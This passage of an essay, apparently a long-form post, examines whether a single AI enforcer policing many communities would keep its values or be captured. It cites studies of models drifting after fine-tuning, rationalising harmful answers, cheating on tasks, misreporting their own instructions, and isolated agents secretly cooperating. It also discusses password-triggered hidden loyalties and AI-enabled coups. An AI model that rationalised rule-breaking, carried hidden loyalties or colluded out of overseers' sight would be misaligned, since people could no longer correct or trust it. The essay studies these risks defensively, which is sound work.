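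If a reinterpretation as large as the one in *Wickard* happened about once every 150 years, an institution would have roughly a 0.1% chance of lasting a thousand years without one. This estimate is very crude, because two well-known cases can't establish how often mandates change. The human record may also be a poor guide to how an AI would behave. Courts and governments replace all their members every few decades, and each generation learns the rules from the last. An AI that could consult its founding judges directly would not have this problem.

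### What later training does to an AI's values

Nobody has an AI enforcer to test, but researchers can train a language model to have certain values and see whether further training changes them. In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o to write code with hidden security flaws. The model then began giving malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect they called emergent misalignment. According to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), the model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions and 6% of the time on a wider set of 48 that Betley's team had fixed in advance. The effect mostly disappeared when the training material presented the same flawed code as examples for a security course.

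Other training material can have a stronger effect. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), training Meta's Llama 3.3 70B on risky financial advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0% to 40.7%. Adjusting the model's internal activity towards honesty lowered the rate only to between 21% and 24%. Preventing misalignment during training may work better than correcting it afterwards. The persona study found a pattern of internal activity in another model that seemed to carry the misalignment, and suppressing that pattern throughout training cut the rate from 27.7% to zero.

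These percentages are rough. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) reports that the measured rate can shift substantially when a different judge scores the same answers, and that researchers still disagree about why such narrow lessons affect other behavior. The change appeared well outside what the lesson covered, which is worrying for an enforcer because inspectors who tested an upgrade only on the task it was meant to improve would miss such a change.

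Ordinary training can weaken values too. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026), researchers trained several models on 60,000 further samples of educational material about chemistry. The success rate of attempts to trick the models into harmful answers rose from about 2% to between 20% and 60%. When the researchers mixed in 3,000 examples from the original safety training, the rate went back to about 2%.

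*Alignment by Socialization* (2026) describes a more extreme version in small simulated networks. The networks first learned a rule of conduct, then trained in an environment that rewarded only finishing the task. Among those that learned only from their latest experience, the probability of breaking the rule rose from below 0.7% to 99.9%. It stayed at or below 0.01% in a network that also kept training on all its earlier experience.

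Both results support storing the original material, but they also show that someone has to keep using it. An enforcer under pressure to learn quickly might decide that it no longer needs the old lessons. Whether the values last also depends on what the system learns next. *Helpfulness Hurts* (2026) finds that training a model to be helpful eroded the compassion for animals it had learned earlier, while training it to write code did not. That result comes from a single fairly small model.

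Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, come closer to testing reinterpretation. They trained OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b to follow a short constitution that included rules against causing harm and gaming evaluations, then rewarded it for breaking those rules. In one experiment, they rewarded it for answering harmful requests disguised in a particular way. Halfway through, models trained on the constitution gave harmful answers to 60% of such requests, compared with 82% for the original model after the same training, but by the end there was little difference.

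The models still remembered their rules. In 92% of their harmful answers, the reasoning they wrote beforehand included an argument that the rules did not apply to the request, compared with 34% for the original model. The text of the rules had survived, like that of the commerce clause, but the models applied them more narrowly to fit what the training rewarded. Continuing to reward obedience to the constitution on other requests slowed this change but did not stop it. Whether the constitution gave reasons for its rules made little difference.

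Some of the training did last. After a separate round of training that rewarded cheating on programming tasks, the models with a constitution still cheated about half as often as the original on a different kind of task. The experiments were also deliberately artificial. Khursheed and colleagues rewarded a small model for misconduct, which no sensible designer would do to an enforcer on purpose, but it could happen by accident. For example, an enforcer rewarded for reducing the number of recorded exit disputes might learn to argue that most complaints were not really about exit.

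### Long runs and self-modification

An enforcer might change just by working for a long time, without further training. Shao and colleagues found that self-modifying agents can become less safe through changes to their parameters, accumulated memories, tools or working procedures, according to the survey *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026). Comparing the enforcer's parameters with a stored original would reveal only the changes to its parameters.

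In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents a simulated job trading stocks. The agents were told to maximise profit, but stakeholders sent messages pressing them to favour the environment instead. Apart from minor fluctuations, all the newer models tested kept to their goal for 30 steps. They did much worse when they took over from GPT-4o-mini, an older model that had already drifted. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly continued that drift. Some others, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 with extended reasoning, identified the correct goal but had trouble acting on it. Only GPT-5.1 recovered consistently across the experiments.

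In one version, models that had recognised the correct goal put new money into the right stocks but kept the wrong ones their predecessor had bought. A new enforcer could similarly decide new cases well but leave old, mistaken rulings in force. That would be a reason to show a successor the founding rules before the case history. Thirty steps is also far less work than a century of disputes, and newer models have since come out.

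In *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, Stroganov (2026) let six models repeatedly rewrite their own system prompts, the standing instructions that shape how a model behaves. Across 54 runs, honesty, clarity and curiosity kept appearing as stated values, even when GPT-4o revised its prompt 101 times in one run. Much of the surrounding wording changed, and about 30% of the distinct words in GPT-4o's prompt were typically new after each revision. The two Claude models always ended the process themselves, usually within a few rounds, while GPT-4o did so in only one of its nine runs. GPT-4o also described one set of changes as a "remarkable evolution", although it had mostly replaced adjectives and headings.

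This is mildly encouraging, but Stroganov measured the content of the prompts rather than the models' behavior. A prompt can still include praise for honesty after the model's idea of honesty has changed. An exchange from the same study suggests why an enforcer's reports about itself might be unreliable. Claude Opus 4.5, asked to review its instructions, complained that they mentioned sycophancy several times. The word did not appear in them, and the model admitted this only after the copy testing it pointed out the error. The copy's catching the error is some support for cross-checking.

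Together, the experiments are better evidence of how weak trained values are now than of what a superintelligence would be like. In Stroganov's study, Claude Opus 4.5 discarded about 72% of the new prompts it drafted for itself, much as Omohundro's agents would refuse a bad upgrade. But today's models can't refuse training in the same way, because their developers decide what they learn. The results suggest that designers should not count on stable values until they have built in that stability and tested it under long use.

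### When nobody outside can correct it

Bostrom points out that when a state goes wrong, neighbouring states give its people somewhere to go and something to imitate. Those states may also outcompete it or intervene, and their inventions may eventually reach its people anyway. None of this can happen to a singleton, because it has no neighbours. He adds that surveillance and control of people's minds might make a singleton permanently stable, because it could prevent any internal challenge from developing.

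Drift would also be harder to notice. An American who wonders whether Congress has too much power can compare the US government with those of Canada or Switzerland. Islanders under a single enforcer could compare one island with another, but the same interpretation of coercion would apply on all of them. If a good singleton kept a variety of societies inside itself, as Bostrom suggests, it would therefore preserve different ways of life without showing anybody what life under a different enforcer was like. Historical records could help people notice drift if the enforcer did not control them.

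Fehlinger ended his message by asking whether the clients could unanimously decide to leave the Sysop. A force that depended on them would give them something like that power, because they could stop paying for it or defeat it. A Sysop that ran every machine in the Solar System would need neither their money nor their cooperation. The communities could correct it only if it let them, and it might not if its values had drifted seriously.

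Several enforcers would restore some outside correction, but they would also raise the chance that at least one drifts. Suppose ten operate independently, each with a 0.1% yearly chance of drift. After a thousand years, the chance that at least one has kept its original values is about 99%, compared with 37% for a single enforcer. But the chance that at least one has drifted is over 99.99%, and on average six of the ten will have drifted. Yudkowsky's argument against independent polises involves the same trade-off. Ten enforcers are safer than one if those that keep their values can restrain those that don't, but more dangerous if one that has drifted can defeat all the others.

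## Whether an enforcer can be protected from capture

Even an enforcer whose values never drift can end up working for one of the communities it polices. Donauwörth, a self-governing German city in the Holy Roman Empire, lost its independence this way. It had a Lutheran council and a small Catholic minority, and a treaty of 1555 protected both faiths in such cities. The council allowed the monks of the local abbey to hold processions but wanted them to keep their banners furled in the streets. The abbot complained, and the emperor's court warned the council not to interfere. In April 1606 the monks marched with their banners flying, and a Protestant crowd attacked them.

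In 1607 Emperor Rudolf II put the city under the imperial ban, which removed its legal protection. By custom, the surrounding district of Swabia, whose leading prince was the Lutheran Duke of Württemberg, should have carried out the sentence. Rudolf, a Catholic, gave the job to Duke Maximilian of Bavaria, a Catholic neighbour from outside the district. Maximilian's troops occupied the city that December. He kept the city as security for his expenses, which it could not pay, and suppressed Protestant worship there. Many Protestant princes walked out of the Diet in 1608, and several of them formed a military alliance that May.

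The rule was reasonable, and the crowd had broken it. But even a rule that meets Buterin's standard of credible neutrality can serve one side if that side's ally enforces it. The Peace of Westphalia later addressed this by requiring equal numbers of Catholics and Protestants on commissions that handled disputes between them. It left Donauwörth's case to a future Diet, and Bavaria kept the city apart from a few years in the eighteenth century.

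### Who might capture an enforcer

Founders have the first opportunity to capture an enforcer, because they write its rules. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council got their vetoes when the UN began in 1945, and amending the UN Charter to remove a veto requires the agreement of all five. The founding islands of an archipelago might similarly reserve the enforcer's senior posts for themselves.

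Insiders can take over an enforcer later. The Praetorian Guard protected Rome's emperors, but in AD 193 its soldiers murdered one and auctioned the throne. Didius Julianus won by promising each man 25,000 sesterces. He lasted about two months, until the general Septimius Severus marched on Rome with legions from the Danube frontier. Severus had a larger army, so the guard could not stop him from disbanding it. He then filled a new guard with his own soldiers and founded a dynasty.

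Suppliers have influence because the enforcer may not understand what it buys from them. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) discusses the case of COMPAS, a program that judges in Wisconsin used to estimate whether defendants would offend again. Its developer treated the workings as a trade secret. In 2016 the state's Supreme Court let judges keep using it in sentencing, with warnings about its limitations, but could not make the company disclose how it worked. Similarly, if an enforcer relied on a company's program to find hidden weapons and the program overlooked the company's home island, perhaps nobody outside the company could tell.

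The communities the enforcer supervises also have reasons to influence it. The economist George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries usually acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit. One of his examples was the Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated American airlines and had not allowed any new major carriers since 1938. The established airlines gained a great deal from each refusal, while the cost to any one passenger was small.

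The same imbalance could arise among islands. Suppose a ruling would bring one island 90 and cost ten others 10 each. It would do more harm than good, since the losses total 100. But the first island would spend up to 90 to get the ruling, while each of the others would spend at most 10 to stop it and would prefer that a neighbour paid. Over many such rulings, the enforcer would mostly hear from the islands with the most to gain.

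Capture of this kind can sometimes be reversed. Congress deregulated the airlines in 1978 and later abolished the board. It could do that because it had authority over the board, but no one would have that authority over a single enforcer at the top of an archipelago.

### What AI changes

People who seize power have always needed the cooperation of many others, who can refuse. Dragu and Polborn (2013), in *The Administrative Foundation of the Rule of Law*, examine why a ruler's officials might refuse to violate human rights. Officials may expect to be punished for the violations when the ruler loses power. Each official's choice also depends on what the others will do, so a law that leads them all to expect refusal can make refusal more likely.

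A ruler's dependence on supporters can also limit him. Myerson (2008), in *The Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State*, argues that a leader needs a council where his supporters can jointly judge him, because otherwise they have little reason to believe his promises of reward. A general who wanted to capture UniGov's military would therefore have to give his captains a way to turn against him.

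Machines might remove both limits. Suppose an unlawful order has to pass through ten officers, each with a 90% chance of obeying. If they decide independently, all ten will obey about 35% of the time. Ten copies of an AI system with the same 90% chance of obeying would all obey 90% of the time if they always decided alike. Real officers influence one another, so the difference would probably be smaller. The threat of a trial after the regime falls also wouldn't deter machines, and the regime wouldn't have to give them a share of the spoils.

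An AI enforcer could work in the communities' favour if developers trained it to refuse unlawful orders, since nobody could threaten its family or offer it a promotion. But the person who wants to give those orders may also control the training.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, set out three ways in which AI could help a small group seize power, all of which would apply to an enforcer:

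- The leaders of an institution could make its whole AI workforce loyal to them. UniGov's commander could replace officers from every island with systems that answered only to him.
- Somebody could build in a secret loyalty. If it took effect only when the system received a particular password, inspectors could run millions of ordinary tests without seeing it. A system that helped to design its successor could pass the loyalty on.
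- A few people could have exclusive access to AI that surpasses human experts at planning, hacking or designing weapons. They might work for a project that is far ahead of its rivals, or they might control access within it.

According to Forethought's summary, the people most likely to attempt a coup are leaders of frontier AI projects, heads of state and military officials, and a coup could happen even in an established democracy. With a machine enforcer, the founder, the supplier and the insider might all be the same person. But a captor who dismissed the human officers would have to trust the machines completely, because no one would be left to overrule them.

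AI could also weaken the communities' control over a dependent force, meaning a common force that they can stop by jointly withholding contributions or by defeating it together. An army that makes its own weapons in automated factories doesn't need yearly contributions, so the communities would have to be able to defeat it.

### Why a captured enforcer might be hard to dislodge

Bryan Caplan, who disputed Cowen's claim that protection agencies would form a cartel, considers how long a tyranny could last in "The Totalitarian Threat", a chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008). He argues that totalitarian rule in the Soviet Union and China gave way to reform because new leaders were unwilling to keep sacrificing lives and wealth to it, not because it performed badly. Stalin and Mao were secure while millions of their people starved, and conditions were better by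 the time reform came. Nazi Germany lost a war before it reached a succession.

Caplan thinks that the successors of totalitarian leaders softened largely because freer countries existed. Party officials could see that people elsewhere were richer and happier, and many lost faith in their own system. A regime could shut out the rest of the world, but then it would fall behind in technology and eventually become easy to conquer. A totalitarian world government would not face this choice. Its officials would have nothing to compare it with, and it could stagnate without a rival overtaking it.

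Caplan thinks better surveillance would matter less than one might expect, because these regimes already controlled dissent by jailing a few thousand people a year. The threat to them came from secret sceptics inside the party who might one day lead it. He suggests that brain scans might expose these sceptics, or that longer lifespans might let a dictator stay in power almost indefinitely. An AI enforcer would make both unnecessary, since it does not age and has no party for sceptics to rise through. The stored copies and majority votes that could protect an enforcer's original values would protect a captor's orders equally well.

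Caplan estimates a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge in the next thousand years and then last for at least a thousand. His estimate is 0.1% if the number of independent countries does not fall, and 25% if it falls to one. He admits that these are guesses. A post on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy also argues that a global tyranny could outlast any earlier one. The post's guess is that a world government would have far less than a 50% chance of becoming totalitarian within a century or two.

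Bostrom objected in correspondence that a democratic world government might prevent tyranny better than today's system of states, for instance by stopping a country from using an AI breakthrough to conquer the rest. Caplan replied that modern communications make it very unlikely that a country could keep such a breakthrough to itself long enough to do so. He expects any world government to begin democratically, so a democratic start does not reassure him.

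An enforcer with two rules would be much smaller than the government Caplan has in mind, and islanders could still compare one island with another. But the safeguard Caplan describes is a country outside the regime's control. Whoever captured a single enforcer could decide which islands stayed different and close any that made people on the others restless.

### Agreeing in advance on when to resist

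Someone who captured the enforcer would not have to fight all the communities if they could pay some of them to stand aside. Weingast (1997), in *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law*, treats this as a coordination problem. A ruler can violate one group's rights with another group's support, and the two groups can stop him only if both resist.

The following payoffs are invented, but they have the structure of his model. An enforcer can leave the islands of North and South alone, or it can take 4 from North, keep 3 and give 1 to South. An island that resists loses 1. Resistance works only if both islands resist, in which case North gets its property back and the enforcer loses power.

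| What happens | Enforcer | North | South |
|---|---|---|---|
| The enforcer leaves both islands alone | 2 | 8 | 8 |
| It plunders North and neither island resists | 5 | 4 | 9 |
| It plunders North and only North resists | 5 | 3 | 9 |
| It plunders North and both islands resist | 0 | 7 | 7 |

If this happens only once, South does best by doing nothing, since it gets 9 instead of 7. North knows this, so it does not resist alone. The enforcer therefore gains by plundering North, and it could have plundered South instead with North's support.

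Repetition gives South a reason to help, much as the buyers in Hadfield and Weingast's model help one another. Suppose that if South stands aside now, neither island ever helps the other again, and the enforcer plunders one of them every year. Helping costs South 2 this year. If both islands value next year's income at 90% of this year's, South should help as long as it expects to be the victim in at least about 24% of later years. If it expects to be the victim less than 20% of the time, it is better off as the enforcer's accomplice even in the long run. Whoever captures the enforcer would therefore want to favour the same island permanently, and the other islands would want to convince that island that it will eventually be plundered too.

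Even islands that are willing to resist need to know when the others will. Weingast argues that they should agree beforehand on limits and all resist the ruler if he violates them. If the ruler expects that response, respecting the limits is in his own interest.

He applies the model to England's Glorious Revolution. In the early 1680s the Tories had supported the Crown against their rivals, the Whigs. James II then turned on the Tories as well, and in 1688 people from both parties invited William of Orange to invade. The Bill of Rights of 1689 barred the Crown from, among other things, raising taxes or keeping an army in peacetime without Parliament's consent. These limits are useful because both parties can see when a king breaks them. A ban on "abusing power" would be much less useful, since whichever party the king favoured would deny that he had broken it.

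An archipelago could choose similarly visible limits, such as a ban on the enforcer's troops landing anywhere without a published court order. Limits on how the enforcer helps people leave their communities would be harder to agree on, since communities would disagree about which raids rescued people who wanted to leave.

Experiments support the emphasis on agreement. In *Coordinating Resistance Through Communication and Repeated Interaction* (Cason and Mui, 2014), participants played a game in which a leader could take money from subordinates, who could resist together. Repeated play was far from enough to deter leaders, and communication between subordinates was critical to getting them to resist together more often. In another experiment, Cason and Mui replaced each person with a group, which is closer to the position of a community. Leaders tried to divide their subordinates, and subordinates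 resisted, about as often as when the players were individuals, and communication could again help. These were laboratory experiments with small stakes, but the results suggest that communities need a way to talk that the enforcer cannot cut off or imitate.

### Dividing control among keyholders

Dividing control over an enforcer could make capture less likely, whereas resistance comes after the enforcer has gone wrong. Suppose the enforcer's weapons work only if at least five of nine keyholders approve, and each keyholder has a 10% chance of coming under someone else's control. If these chances are independent, the probability that five or more are captured is about 0.09%.

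If there is also a 5% chance of a single event that captures all nine, such as a flaw in the locks or a family that secretly employs every keyholder, the total risk rises to about 5.1% (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.0009). Almost all of that risk comes from the shared cause, so even requiring all nine to approve would leave it at about 5%.

AI guards would be especially exposed to this problem if they all ran on the same model, because a hidden loyalty in one would be in all of them. The next table keeps each guard's 10% chance of being captured individually and adds a 5% chance, for each model, that someone captures every guard running on it.

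| How the nine guards are built | Chance that five or more are captured |
|---|---|
| All nine run on one model | 5.1% |
| Three run on each of three models | 2.3% |
| Each runs on a different model | 0.5% |

Using different models helps a lot, provided they really differ. Nine models from nine companies might still share training data or run on chips from the same factory. Guards might also cooperate without their owners' permission. METR, which evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that agents meant to be isolated from one another had communicated and acted together.

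Requiring more keys protects against separate captures, but it makes the enforcer easier to paralyse. If seven of the nine keyholders had to approve, a captor would need to control seven to use the weapons. With independent risks, the chance of that is only about three in a million. But any three keyholders could then block the weapons, and the chance that at least three are captured is about 5.3%. Blocking the weapons would be enough for an aggressor that only wanted to keep the enforcer from intervening.

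Formal models of a king's council lead to a similar difficulty. In Li, Roland and Xie's *Hobbesian Wars and Separation of Powers* (2022), council members can fight for the throne, and the winner can persecute one of them if the council votes for it. Civil peace is secure only if the vote must be unanimous. Under any weaker rule, every member could fight for the throne in every period. But unanimity is hard to apply to an enforcer. An accused island with a vote can veto its own punishment, as Russia did over Ukraine, while excluding the accused's vote removes the protection that unanimity gave innocent islands.

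### Whether people could supervise a more capable authority

Keyholders can stop an improper order only if they recognise it as improper. Rost asks whether people could supervise an AI system far more capable than any human institution, even if the system tried to follow its mandate. It would have authority over a limited task, such as checking treaty compliance, and human institutions could suspend it or decline to renew it. A machine that enforced the common rules could fit this description.

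Rost examines six requirements for the authority. Citizens should be able to accept the reasons for its decisions, hold it accountable, and correct it or shut it down. It should not have unchecked power to interfere in their lives. It should act only where lower levels of government cannot, and the wider system should survive its failure. Rost finds problems with all six and considers four of the problems structural, meaning they would arise however people built the system. Meeting the other two requirements, accountability and correction, depends at least partly on technical progress.

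Existing institutions work because one safeguard can compensate for another. A central bank's reasoning may be hard to follow, but legislators can question its governor, compare inflation with the target and appoint someone else. Rost argues that with a far more capable authority, several safeguards would fail together because they all require people to be able to judge what it is doing. Overseers who can't do that can't tell whether an explanation is honest or when to contest a decision. The nine keyholders could all fail for this same reason, whoever was chosen, as long as they were all human.

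Rost distinguishes reasoning that people cannot inspect, which better tools might reveal, from reasoning that no human could follow even with full access. Only the second kind is a permanent problem. People might still judge the authority by its results, as patients judge a doctor without understanding how the treatment works. But a much more capable system could predict which results they would look at and shape those results.

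Rost suggests confining such a system to areas where people can assess outcomes, and having several systems check one another. Stopping invasions fits the first condition better than guaranteeing exit does, because people would not see any prisoners the enforcer missed. It would also be hard to check a claim that the enforcer had prevented a war by acting early.

Rost discusses the objection that the requirements guarantee the conclusion because they come from theories about governments that citizens can understand. Rost answers that the same requirements give mixed results for courts, banks and the European Union, so the framework does not condemn everything. This defends the framework, but the conclusion still depends heavily on the size of the gap between the overseers and the AI system. Rost calls the gap radical when overseers can no longer evaluate the system independently, and nobody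 knows whether people assisted by other AI systems could still do so.

Small expansions of the mandate are another danger. Rost expects communities to hand over more tasks voluntarily because the system performs the first ones so well. The system might also exceed its mandate in a crisis and receive approval afterwards. A captor could use either route without breaking a rule.

### Remedies that need power behind them

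The European Union has a procedure for resisting such expansion. National parliaments can object that a proposed law should be left to the member states, and if enough of them do, the European Commission must review it. Rost describes the first time this happened, in 2012, when twelve parliaments objected to a proposed regulation on the right to collective action. The Commission was free to go ahead but withdrew the proposal, saying it lacked support in the Council, where member governments vote. It did not accept the parliaments' objection. The parliaments succeeded because their governments could have blocked the law anyway.

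Expiry dates have the same weakness. A Roman dictator received sweeping powers for at most six months. Rost gives the example of Cincinnatus, who dealt with a military crisis in 458 BC and resigned after sixteen days. The people around him expected him to step down and could have punished him if he hadn't. In 82 BC Sulla became dictator without a time limit after his soldiers had won him a civil war, and nobody in Rome could hold him to six months.

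Elections would also need other safeguards to support them, because whoever captured the enforcer might cancel them. Even an honest enforcer could be hard for voters to supervise. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that voters already know too little about their national governments and that a world government would make the problem worse.

While the enforcer is being built, its designers can reduce the chance of capture by dividing the keys, using several models, publishing the code and searching for hidden loyalties. These precautions require no power from the communities. After a capture, though, the captor can replace the keyholders and appoint new inspectors, and only someone outside the enforcer's control can object effectively. Weingast's agreed limits, a refusal to renew the mandate and a threat to withhold money all require communities that can still feed and defend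 themselves without the enforcer's permission.

Such communities would also be harder to police. An island with enough force to hold off a captured enforcer could also hold off an honest one that came to free its prisoners. The communities could reduce this problem by keeping some of their forces in a joint reserve, with its own commanders, weapons and communications, that no island could use alone. Anyone who captured the enforcer would then have to take the reserve as well, and an island holding prisoners could not call on the reserve without persuading the others.
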